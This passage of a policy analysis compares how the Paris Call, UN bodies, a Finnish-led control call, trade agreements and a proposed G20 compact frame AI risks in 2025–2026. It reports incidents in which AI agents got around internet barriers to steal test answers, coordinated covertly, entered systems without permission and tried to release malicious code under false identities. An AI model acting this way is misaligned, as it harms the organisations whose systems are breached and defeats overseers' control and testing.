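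By the next morning the list had changed. The version on Government.nl adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, but has only nine companies because it omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI. It also omits the civil society groups. Neither government explains the differences.

Britain signed this French text on AI after refusing to sign one in 2025. The new text addresses security threats and gives some account of who would do what, both of which a British spokesperson had found lacking in the earlier one. Britain's change of position is consistent with the reasons it gave in 2025, which makes it less likely that those reasons were merely a polite excuse for following the United States.

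The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Stanciuc reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The United States has therefore signed neither French text, one of which hardly mentioned risk while the other was largely about it. Its reluctance to sign international declarations on AI apparently does not depend on how much they focus on danger, although it did endorse the New Delhi declaration, which made no requests.

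The governments have also published slightly different texts. In the versions on the Élysée and Dutch sites, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification. According to the time stamps, Canada published its page just under an hour before France did, so it may have copied an earlier draft. Canadian officials edited the page again that evening without adding the word. The omission may also have been deliberate, but nothing on either page supports that.

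"Verification" is a term from arms control, where it means inspections and other ways of checking that parties keep their promises. Applied to AI, it could mean checking whether a company or state has trained and tested its models as it claims. This is more intrusive than transparency, because someone other than the party making the claim judges whether it is true. But the word occurs only once in the Paris Call, and none of the three commitments includes it. The difference has no practical effect for now, though it could matter later if a negotiator wants to quote the Paris Call as precedent and has to choose a version.

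Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) has the single word "sécurité" in its title where the English has "safety and security". The body of the text distinguishes AI that is "sûre" (safe) from AI that is "sécurisée" (secure), but a French reader who sees only the title could easily think the document is about cybersecurity.

### Promises without shared limits

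The French safety group CeSIA immediately complained that the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no common limits on risk. The companies' pledge in Seoul at least included thresholds and a deadline, but the Paris Call has neither. Developers must have the means to shut a model down, but they are not required to use them in any particular situation.

Some of the promises also include qualifications that weaken them. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording commits a company that already lets outsiders test its models to keep doing so, but commits other companies to very little.

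The stronger-sounding undertaking, to comply strictly with national safety standards, adds no new requirement, because companies must already follow binding standards in countries that have set them and have nothing to comply with elsewhere. But by signing, a company publicly accepts that such standards are legitimate, which a government could hold against it if it later lobbied against them.

CeSIA's criticism is fair on enforcement, but it would apply to every international text on AI since 2023. Compared with those texts, the Paris Call does reasonably well. An outsider can ask OpenAI whether it has a shutdown mechanism that works during training, or ask the Canadian government where the shared repository is. The 2025 statement gave outsiders no basis for asking its signatories questions like these about any frontier risk.

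### From the spring to the autumn of 2026

Much happened between the two texts, most of it in the last seven months. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and the US order against the company followed in June. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, describes the incidents that came later that summer in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the journal Le Grand Continent. From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they had been given, getting around barriers meant to cut them off from the internet. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were also supposed to have no internet access, entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

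People in the industry were asking for restraint at the same time. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

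Other governments acted before France did. On 21 September, the office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, released the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models with the support of Germany, Spain, Canada and others. France was not on the list, though Le Monde Informatique cautions that a missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition. Two days later, the Security Council met on AI at France's request and under its presidency. *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Macron devoted an entire meeting of his defence council to AI on 14 October, but that parliament had still not debated a cybersecurity law on which French companies' obligations depend, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

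### The reasons French officials gave

Barrot writes that he called the Security Council meeting because very serious accidents had happened even though the companies had promised to make their models more secure, because models can act outside the limits their designers set, and because it would be naive to think governments know of every incident. He also calls Hugging Face a Franco-American platform, so one of the victims was partly French. This is good evidence that events changed the French foreign ministry's behaviour, but it concerns the New York meeting, not the one at the Élysée seven weeks later.

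The best source on the Paris Call itself is what Macron wrote on the day, which Stanciuc reproduces. He wrote that AI was advancing very fast and that this brings real risks to collective security, adding that "we have already seen it". He did not say which events he meant, and he did not mention the calls for a slowdown. The signatories promise to report "AI control incidents", a term that fits what happened at Hugging Face rather well, but they don't name that event either. The word "pauses" appears in the Paris Call only in a list of ways to stop a model.

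The Élysée has also denied that a recent series of cyberattacks on France prompted the October defence council, saying that it had planned the meeting months earlier. This deserves some caution, both because a government has reasons to avoid appearing to react to headlines and because the report comes from Le Figaro by way of Balakirev (2026), *Макрон созвал совет по нацбезопасности из-за ИИ*, a short item from the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. But the Élysée's account is consistent with other dates.

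The French had begun to change their language before July, so the summer's incidents cannot have started the change, though they may well explain its last step. Digital ministers named chemical and biological weapons at the Paris meeting in May, and Macron argued for better regulation of frontier models at Evian on the G7's closing day in June, more than three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. In May and June the French hosts and their guests worried about what malicious people would do with AI. Loss of control appears in November, after models had acted in ways that nobody had asked for. This is roughly the order to expect if new evidence drives the wording, since hacking skills became the main worry with the spring's models and loss of control with the summer's incidents.

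### Other French texts from the same weeks

Macron was still interested in growth. On 2 December, 23 days after the Paris Call, his office published another call, Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), for a summit of technology founders. The same day it announced a public-private initiative for "sovereign" European research on AI. On 3 December, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that he had called for more public and private money so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China, and had warned companies not to replace junior staff with language models.

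The day after the Paris Call, the Élysée also issued a separate document on present harms. Its *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter on safer AI for children, belongs to an international coalition on children's rights and protection.

Within a month, one presidency endorsed separate texts on frontier risk, children and industry. It had done something similar in February 2025, when some two dozen governments endorsed a declaration on human control of AI weapons alongside a summit whose main statement excluded military uses. The French state had several concerns about AI both times, and which ones it put in writing depended on the occasion. This favours the view that a forum's purpose matters, although here the host had chosen the purpose.

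The G7's foreign ministers met in Paris on the same two days, 9 and 10 November. Germany, Italy, Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU all sent representatives. France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026) begins with Ukraine and covers ceasefire talks, air defence, energy and the country's financing needs for 2027. The declaration is a poor comparison for a text written by people who had met only to discuss AI, because foreign ministers meeting during a European war have a crowded agenda, and we could infer little about their views on frontier risk from whether they mentioned AI.

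The fact that there were two meetings is more informative. France held the G7 presidency and had the group's foreign ministers in the city, but it did not make the Paris Call a G7 document. That would have required the agreement of the United States, which did not sign the Paris Call. Among G7 members, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom had signed by 10 November, but Germany, Italy and the United States had not. Because Macron could invite whom he liked and publish the names of those who signed, he could keep loss of control in the text without persuading the countries that did not sign. This looks like small-scale forum shopping in which the host created the forum he needed, though no French official has described it that way.

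### How much the pair says about hosts

Macron's two meetings produced texts with almost no dangers in common, which is evidence against the idea that each host has a fixed view of AI that appears in whatever it hosts. But France shared the chair in February 2025 with India, whose own declaration a year later did not contain the word "risk", so Indian officials may have insisted on leaving frontier risk out. The French envoy's remarks are enough to explain the omission, though they do not rule out Indian pressure.

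A looser version of the idea is still plausible. Perhaps a host writes what it currently thinks, and Macron's thinking changed. Bouverot was dismissive in early 2025 and Barrot was alarmed in autumn 2026, which suggests such a change. But an envoy preparing a summit about investment and a foreign minister chairing the Security Council might have disagreed even in the same month. A fair test would need the same official's views on both dates, or internal papers.

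The effects of the other explanations can't be separated either. The number of governments fell from nearly 60 to six, which should make it easier to agree on specific language. The 2026 meeting was about security and included heads of frontier laboratories, while the 2025 summit covered subjects ranging from energy to languages. Models became much more dangerous in the meantime, and governments had watched two companies lose control of them in tests. Each of these changes would push the wording in the direction it took, and with one case and four or five possible causes, nobody can work out how much each contributed.

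A draft of the Paris Call from October 2026 could show whether loss of control was in the French proposal from the beginning or was added when the companies and the Canadian, Finnish and Dutch governments joined. Those three governments had already backed the September call for human control, which France had not signed, so it is worth checking whether the phrase came from them. The leaked draft of January 2025 was useful in the same way, since it disproved the popular story that an American speech had changed the February 2025 text.

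## The United Nations: General Assembly and Security Council

The UN allows a closer comparison than the two French meetings, which had the same host government but differed in almost every other way. Every member of the Security Council also sits in the General Assembly, and diplomats from the same missions in New York speak in both, but the two bodies have different mandates. Governments in the Assembly have mostly treated AI as a question of development, while the Council may take it up only as a matter of international peace and security.

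The two bodies also leave different kinds of records. The Assembly has negotiated resolutions on AI, which all 193 members had to find acceptable. The Council's main AI meetings were briefings and debates, where each speaker read a statement and nobody had to agree on a text. A Council speech is therefore best compared with a speech in the Assembly rather than with its resolutions.

### Four Assembly texts

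The United States led the Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which members adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. *Seizing the Opportunities of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems for Sustainable Development* covers only the "non-military domain". Its preamble lists the dangers of badly designed or malicious AI. Most are present harms, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy, or obstacles to development, such as wider digital divides. The list ends with accidents and threats from malicious actors, which it does not explain further.

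Less than five months earlier, the same American administration had accepted the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" at Bletchley. The text it led when it sought the support of the whole General Assembly contained nothing comparable.

China led the next resolution, on building countries' capacity to use AI, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. In this resolution, the main danger is that poorer countries will fall behind. The sponsors proposed training, exchanges and help with infrastructure. They also called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which was probably a complaint about American limits on exports of advanced chips. The United States still joined the consensus.

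That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology attached to a broader Pact for the Future. The first two of its five objectives concern digital divides and access to the digital economy, and the last concerns AI governance. Governments acknowledged "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and a need for human oversight of technology. On specific harms, they wrote about hate speech, discrimination and deceptive content, and asked companies to label AI-generated material.

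The compact promised a scientific panel and a regular discussion among governments, and the Assembly set up both in August 2025.

| Text | Dangers | Access and development |
|---|---|---|
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | Bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, weaker information integrity, accidents, malicious actors | The stated purpose, with a long list of ways to help developing countries |
| China-led resolution, July 2024 | Mainly unequal capacity | Nearly all of the text |
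| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Unknown "risks for humanity", hate speech, discrimination, deceptive content | Two of five objectives, and part of the objective on AI |
| Resolution on the panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | None in detail, since the panel is to assess them | One of several topics for the Dialogue |

None of the four texts mentions biological weapons or AI systems that escape control. This may reflect the Assembly's interest in development, or large groups may settle for vague language on disputed risks. The texts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. They also don't show that developing countries kept frontier risk out, because the United States wrote the first draft of the first resolution and could have included it.

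### What the panel and the Dialogue have produced

The scientific panel has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The United States objected to the panel, and in February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the list of members. The resolution asks the panel for a yearly summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and allows shorter briefs on particular subjects.

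One of those briefs, published as the Assembly opened its new session in September 2026, contains the panel's analysis of the breach at Hugging Face. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation (2026), highlights one of its details, that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

The General Assembly gave the panel a development mandate limited to civil AI, yet the panel published one of the fullest official accounts of AI agents slipping out of control. However, its members are scientists who serve in a personal capacity, and they did not need 193 governments to approve each sentence.

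Of the two bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the one that belongs to governments. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, launched it in New York in September 2025, and a second full meeting, after the one in Geneva, is due in New York in 2027. Members decided in advance that each meeting would end with a summary by its co-chairs, and that consultations on "common understandings" would wait until the second. The Geneva session was therefore not meant to produce an agreed list of dangers, and its summary is weaker evidence than a declaration would be. Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority* quotes Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a London policy institute, calling the creation of the two bodies a "symbolic triumph".

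### The Council from 2023 to 2025

Britain held the Council's rotating monthly presidency in July 2023 and used it to call the Council's first formal meeting on AI. Two outside experts came closest to discussing loss of control. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke of a risk of human extinction, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned about systems that behave unpredictably as well as misuse. Guterres was alarmed by what might happen if AI were combined with nuclear weapons or biotechnology.

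Most governments were less specific. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI and wanted experts to spend several years on the subject in specialised forums first.

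Council members also arranged informal sessions. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, lists one on hate speech and disinformation, which Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023, and another on safe and inclusive AI in April 2025.

Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, chaired the second formal meeting, in December 2024. He began with the benefits, including new medicines and better predictions of natural disasters. VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good* quotes him warning of cyberattacks that are more destructive and harder to trace, and of repressive governments using AI to watch journalists. One of the two invited scientists was Yann LeCun of Meta, a well-known sceptic about runaway AI.

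On 24 September 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a Security Council debate that was open to countries outside the Council. Yoshua Bengio listed loss of human control among the risks relevant to the Council, along with biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and extreme concentrations of power. The UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, shows that most national leaders worried more about weapons. Slovenia's president said that Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine had become testing grounds for military technology. Pakistan's defence minister thought that AI made it easier to go to war and left less time for diplomacy. Guterres asked for a ban on weapons that operate without human control, and for every decision about nuclear weapons to stay with people.

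A surprising amount of the debate concerned development. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Russia's representative estimated AI's contribution to the world economy, then discussed jobs and the digital divide. The Council's purpose is to maintain peace and security, and several speakers did not connect these concerns to it, though they could have done so by mentioning social tension.

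The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI and named "so-called 'existential risks'" among the fixations he said endanger progress. His objection was broader than that of Russia, which in 2023 had wanted to move the discussion to other forums.

These debates led to little collective action. The most explicit text to follow the 2025 debate was a joint statement by only four of the fifteen members. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued it on 31 December, as the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes.

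### Loss of control reaches the Council

The Council met on 23 September 2026 under a French presidency. Security Council Report considered this the first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN panel, spoke alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

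Delangue's company had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents during the five-day breach. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May at RubyGems, a software-sharing service. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

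Bengio told ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry, and wanted governments to license frontier AI. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei's requests also covered misuse. They included a ban on letting AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

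The governments disagreed mainly over what to do. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wanted the pace of development to match people's ability to understand and control the risks, and called for common rules made at the UN. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for equal attention to development and security. Russia agreed that people must control AI but wanted each state to decide how, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or build new global structures.

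France also had to explain why the Council was the right place for the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This is an argument about proliferation, which the Council has dealt with for decades. In his article a month later, Barrot put more weight on the models' own behaviour. The Council's mandate may have affected how France justified the meeting more than why it wanted one.

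Two months later, on 24 November 2026, the Council returned to the subject of armed conflict. It discussed AI in targeting, drones and disinformation, and Guterres told members that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (UN News, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). The Council's mandate had not changed since September, but the member holding the presidency each month proposes the subject of such meetings, so the same mandate has covered topics from hate speech to runaway agents.

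### The same governments in both bodies

The clearest evidence that a forum's mandate affects what a government says there comes from the United States in 2024. In March, its diplomats led a General Assembly resolution on sustainable development that excluded military AI. In December, Blinken spoke to the Security Council about hackers and surveillance. The same administration was responsible for both, and neither occasion required it to mention loss of control. Some of the difference may come from format, because the resolution was a text for 193 governments and Blinken's remarks were a speech.

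On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the Assembly that AI could be "one of the great things ever" but also dangerous. He proposed an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. The next day, Kratsios told the Council that existential risks were a distraction and that the UN should not govern AI, a speech that the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praises for its firmness. Contrary to what the two bodies' mandates would suggest, Trump raised weapons in the Assembly, which is concerned with development, while Kratsios discussed productivity and innovation in the Council, which is concerned with peace. Kratsios's work on technology policy probably explains his speech better than the venue does.

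China's message changed very little between the Assembly and the Council. Its 2024 Assembly resolution was about capacity-building. In the Council, its vice-minister spoke of inclusive development in 2025, and its ambassador spoke a year later of balancing development with security. African governments also brought their concern about unequal access from the Assembly into the Council.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked for independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about incidents and near misses. The next day he spoke to the Security Council about autonomous weapons. He had warned about them there repeatedly, so he seems to adjust his emphasis to the setting in a way that most governments do not.

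The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's annual general debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. It also reports that the UN identified control, accountability and fair access as prominent themes. UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) says 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. Its count is perhaps higher because it included other events during the same week. Before the session, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

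Control became a prominent subject in both bodies within days, after a summer of incidents. This timing is consistent with events driving the language. The bodies' different mandates explain it less well, although Assembly members continued to raise access and the Council heard more about weapons.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Some governments acted without waiting for the General Assembly or the Security Council. On 21 September 2026, during the Assembly's high-level week, when national leaders gather in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters. Because it was not tabled as an Assembly resolution, it did not need a vote or consensus. They published the names of the leaders who supported it and left the list open.

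The short text is available in full as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". This description closely fits the summer's incidents, though the leaders did not name OpenAI or Hugging Face. They also did not mention biological weapons, cybercrime by people, discrimination or jobs. Their choice of risks is further evidence that events affect the wording.

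They made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
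- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds".

The Call does not define any thresholds, but it says governments should meet when a model reaches one. The demand for mandatory testing is less clear because it is addressed to companies, and a company cannot make a rule mandatory for its competitors. The leaders who signed could do that through their own parliaments, but they did not promise to.

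The leaders also raised development. They wanted to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and the second demand applies this concern to who can test a model. That wording would have helped win support outside Europe. The first list has 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most of the countries are European, but the list also includes Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Australia and Canada. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, when the Dutch government published the text.

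None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was on the list. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that Japan and India were also absent. The absences don't all mean the same thing, and France and Britain may have preferred initiatives of their own. France called a Council meeting on the subject two days later, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Both governments signed the Paris Call in November.

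The American absence is easier to explain because the third demand calls for the kind of body that Kratsios told the Council he opposed. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026), Gold argues that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with China's leader, Xi Jinping. China's absence is more puzzling because, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN. There is no official explanation, but Beijing may have disliked joining a text that two Nordic governments wrote and others could only endorse. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow American–Chinese deal on AI incidents from the same period, so neither power was refusing to discuss the problem.

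The absence of the United States and China matters because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. An institution without either government would have to rely on whatever access the companies chose to give. The signatories could still influence those companies by setting conditions for selling in their markets, particularly the EU's, but the Call does not propose this.

The Call had some effect inside the UN. Guterres welcomed it at once, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm. On 23 November he and the government of Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, where participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call (Telecompaper's *UN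 Special Summit on AI Safety*).

The Bridgetown Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors, so that every country would have basic computing power. Bridgetown, like Seoul in 2024, combined human control of AI and access to it in one programme. Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them.

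## Trade bodies and defence ministries

Governments have broadened what both the General Assembly and the Security Council discuss. Trade and defence officials have narrower jobs, so their meetings are a stricter test of whether a forum's purpose affects which AI dangers governments name there. Trade officials want to know whether a country's AI rules make it harder for foreign firms to sell there, and defence officials want to know whether an AI system will do what a commander expects. Neither group has an obvious reason to ask whether a private laboratory could lose control of a model it has not released.

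### Growth, gaps and trust

In *Trading with Intelligence* (2024), WTO staff estimated that AI could add almost 14 percentage points to the growth of world trade by 2040 if every country adopted it and productivity rose quickly, and just under 7 points if adoption was slow and uneven. The *World Trade Report 2025* estimated that trade in 2040 would be 34 to 37 per cent higher than without AI. The two reports use different assumptions, so the higher figures in 2025 do not show that the staff had become more optimistic. The 2025 report also counts restrictions on trade in AI-related goods, which rose from about 130 in 2012 to nearly 500 in 2024.

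Both reports mostly discuss dangers that trade economists would think of. Poor countries may miss the gains, a few firms may dominate the market, and conflicting national rules may split it up. The staff accept that governments have to make AI trustworthy, and ask how they can do so without obstructing trade more than necessary. WTO members did not negotiate either report, so both give the views of trade economists and are only a rough guide to what governments would agree on.

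The OECD has an economic mandate, but its AI principles also address human control of AI. The principles, which members adopted in 2019 and revised in May 2024, cover inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. The revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This comes quite close to addressing loss of control, although it could apply equally to a faulty credit-scoring program. The OECD may have been ready to add it because the expert group that prepared the original principles included engineers, academics and campaigners, or because the revision came six months after the Bletchley summit.

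At Osaka in 2019, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. In New Delhi in 2023 they promised a "pro-innovation" approach that would take account of risks, less than two months before many of the same governments signed a declaration at Bletchley that used the word "catastrophic". Brazil's presidency in 2024 emphasised inequality and work. South Africa's in 2025 produced an initiative to expand AI in Africa, at a summit that the United States boycotted. The emphasis on access survived two changes of host, which fits the idea that a forum's purpose influences how it frames AI, but the similar development interests of India, Brazil and South Africa could also explain it.

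The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026. *US pushes ‘hands-off’ AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry* (The News International, 2026) describes a meeting of commerce ministers and technology executives in North Carolina that September, at which American officials planned to argue for light regulation. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), a White House official said that Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead while it was still divided at home.

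### How a safety rule becomes a trade problem

Trade law allows safety rules but requires governments to justify them. For goods, the main text is the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Under it, a country could have to justify a rule that nobody may sell a household robot run by a frontier model until the model has passed a test for dangerous capabilities.

A foreign manufacturer could ask its own government to complain to the WTO. A panel would first check whether the measure was a compulsory rule about a product's characteristics, as this one probably is. It would then ask whether the rule treated foreign robots worse than similar domestic ones. A threshold that covered every imported model and no local one would look suspicious, even if the drafters had chosen it for good technical reasons.

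The panel would also ask whether the rule restricted trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, which under the agreement can include human safety or national security. It has to consider how much the rule contributes to the aim, how far it restricts trade, and how bad the consequences would be if the government did nothing. It would also compare the rule with alternatives, such as accepting a test already done in the exporter's country.

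In a trade dispute, a government can raise catastrophic risk only to defend its own rules. It would have a strong case for strict testing if it had good evidence that a model could help people make biological weapons. It would have more trouble proving that a rule was necessary if it feared something unprecedented, such as a model deceiving its testers. Trade law doesn't require certainty about a danger, but a rule is easier to defend when experts already know how to measure the danger.

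The agreement requires governments to use international standards where they exist and are suitable. A safety rule that follows one is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can try to rebut this. A government that wanted to test frontier models would be safer from a complaint if an international body had agreed on the tests first. The thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, but never produced, would therefore be useful in trade law.

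These rules cover goods, but a chatbot that customers use over the internet is probably a service, which falls under a different WTO agreement. That agreement has its own exceptions for public order, health and security, and a government's freedom to act depends partly on which markets it agreed to open. Most frontier models reach foreign customers this way, so the law is least settled where governments are most likely to want to use it.

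### Source-code clauses

Source code is the human-readable set of instructions that programmers write. Software companies have long worried that a government might demand their code as a condition of entering a market and then pass it to local competitors. American firms were particularly worried about China.

The Trans-Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP, in force since 2018, forbids members from requiring access to foreign-owned source code as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, has no such limit and also protects algorithms expressed in the code. An exception lets regulators and courts obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, provided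 that they protect it from disclosure.

A hypothetical Canadian law requires a foreign company to give its training code and model weights to a safety institute before selling a frontier model in Canada. An American developer objects.

The training code is plainly source code, and Canada is demanding it as a condition of sale, so the USMCA ban applies unless an exception does. The exception would very likely cover an inspector's request for one model's code after an accident. It less clearly covers a standing demand for every developer's code, because the word "specific" suggests a particular case. Canada could argue that each model gets its own inspection, but the developer could reply that a routine condition of sale is what the negotiators wanted to prevent.

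Weights are harder to classify. Nobody writes them as instructions, so on an ordinary reading they are neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in it. A company might still argue that they deserve the same protection because the model's behaviour depends so heavily on them. If the ordinary reading is right, the clause protects a frontier model's code but not its weights, which are more revealing and more valuable.

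Safety institutes do much of their testing by putting questions to a model and studying its answers, and a source-code clause hardly affects this work. The clause matters more for checks inside the developer's systems, such as confirming that the model on sale is the one the institute tested, or searching the training code for signs that the company taught the model to recognise tests.

If the inspection exception failed, Canada could turn to the USMCA's general exceptions, but it would have to show that the measure was necessary, for example to protect life. It could also invoke the essential security exception, which leaves much more to each government's own judgement. The rules of an economic agreement would therefore give Canadian lawyers a reason to call the inspection a security measure, whatever the officials who designed it had in mind.

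Negotiators have since moved in different directions. The US trade representative withdrew support for source-code rules at the WTO in October 2023, saying Congress needed room to regulate technology companies, and the e-commerce text that about 80 WTO members settled on in 2024 has no such clause. The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, keeps the ban but lets regulators and testing bodies see code before or after a product goes on sale. That wording would fit the Canadian scheme much better, and it also fits the EU's own AI Act, under which the European Commission can seek access to a general-purpose model and, if need be, its source code. In October 2025, Malaysia agreed in a trade deal with the United States not to demand source code from American firms as a condition of doing business.

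Supporters of the clauses also make a safety argument. Every government office that holds a copy of a model's code or weights is one more place where somebody can steal it, and criminals could remove the safeguards from stolen weights. This is a good reason to limit how inspectors store and handle the material, but a weaker reason to deny them access.

The clauses protect foreign-owned software, so they do not stop the United States from demanding code from an American laboratory. They do restrict countries that buy frontier models from abroad, as nearly all countries do.

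### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20, an economic forum, to address human control of AI directly. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), has four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants agreement:

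- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Loss of control comes first in this list and misuse last. Burnham's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him calling this a "dangerous tipping point" and saying that it had come much closer in recent months. None of the summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi had mentioned recursive self-improvement, though G7 officials had listed models that train other models in their 2023 code.

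Burnham cited briefings from Britain's AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI laboratories. He also mentioned a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays benefits, and said its speed suggested the attackers had used AI. He responded to this case of misuse mainly with a cybersecurity bill and a review of government defences. The warnings about self-improvement seem to have influenced the Compact more than the cyberattack did.

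The G20 is an unusual forum for self-improving AI, but it has dealt with a cross-border danger before. At the 2009 London summit, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the world's financial system. They were reacting to a crisis that had already cost their countries a great deal of money, and finance ministers understood the subject. By contrast, no existing group of G20 ministers is responsible for self-improving AI.

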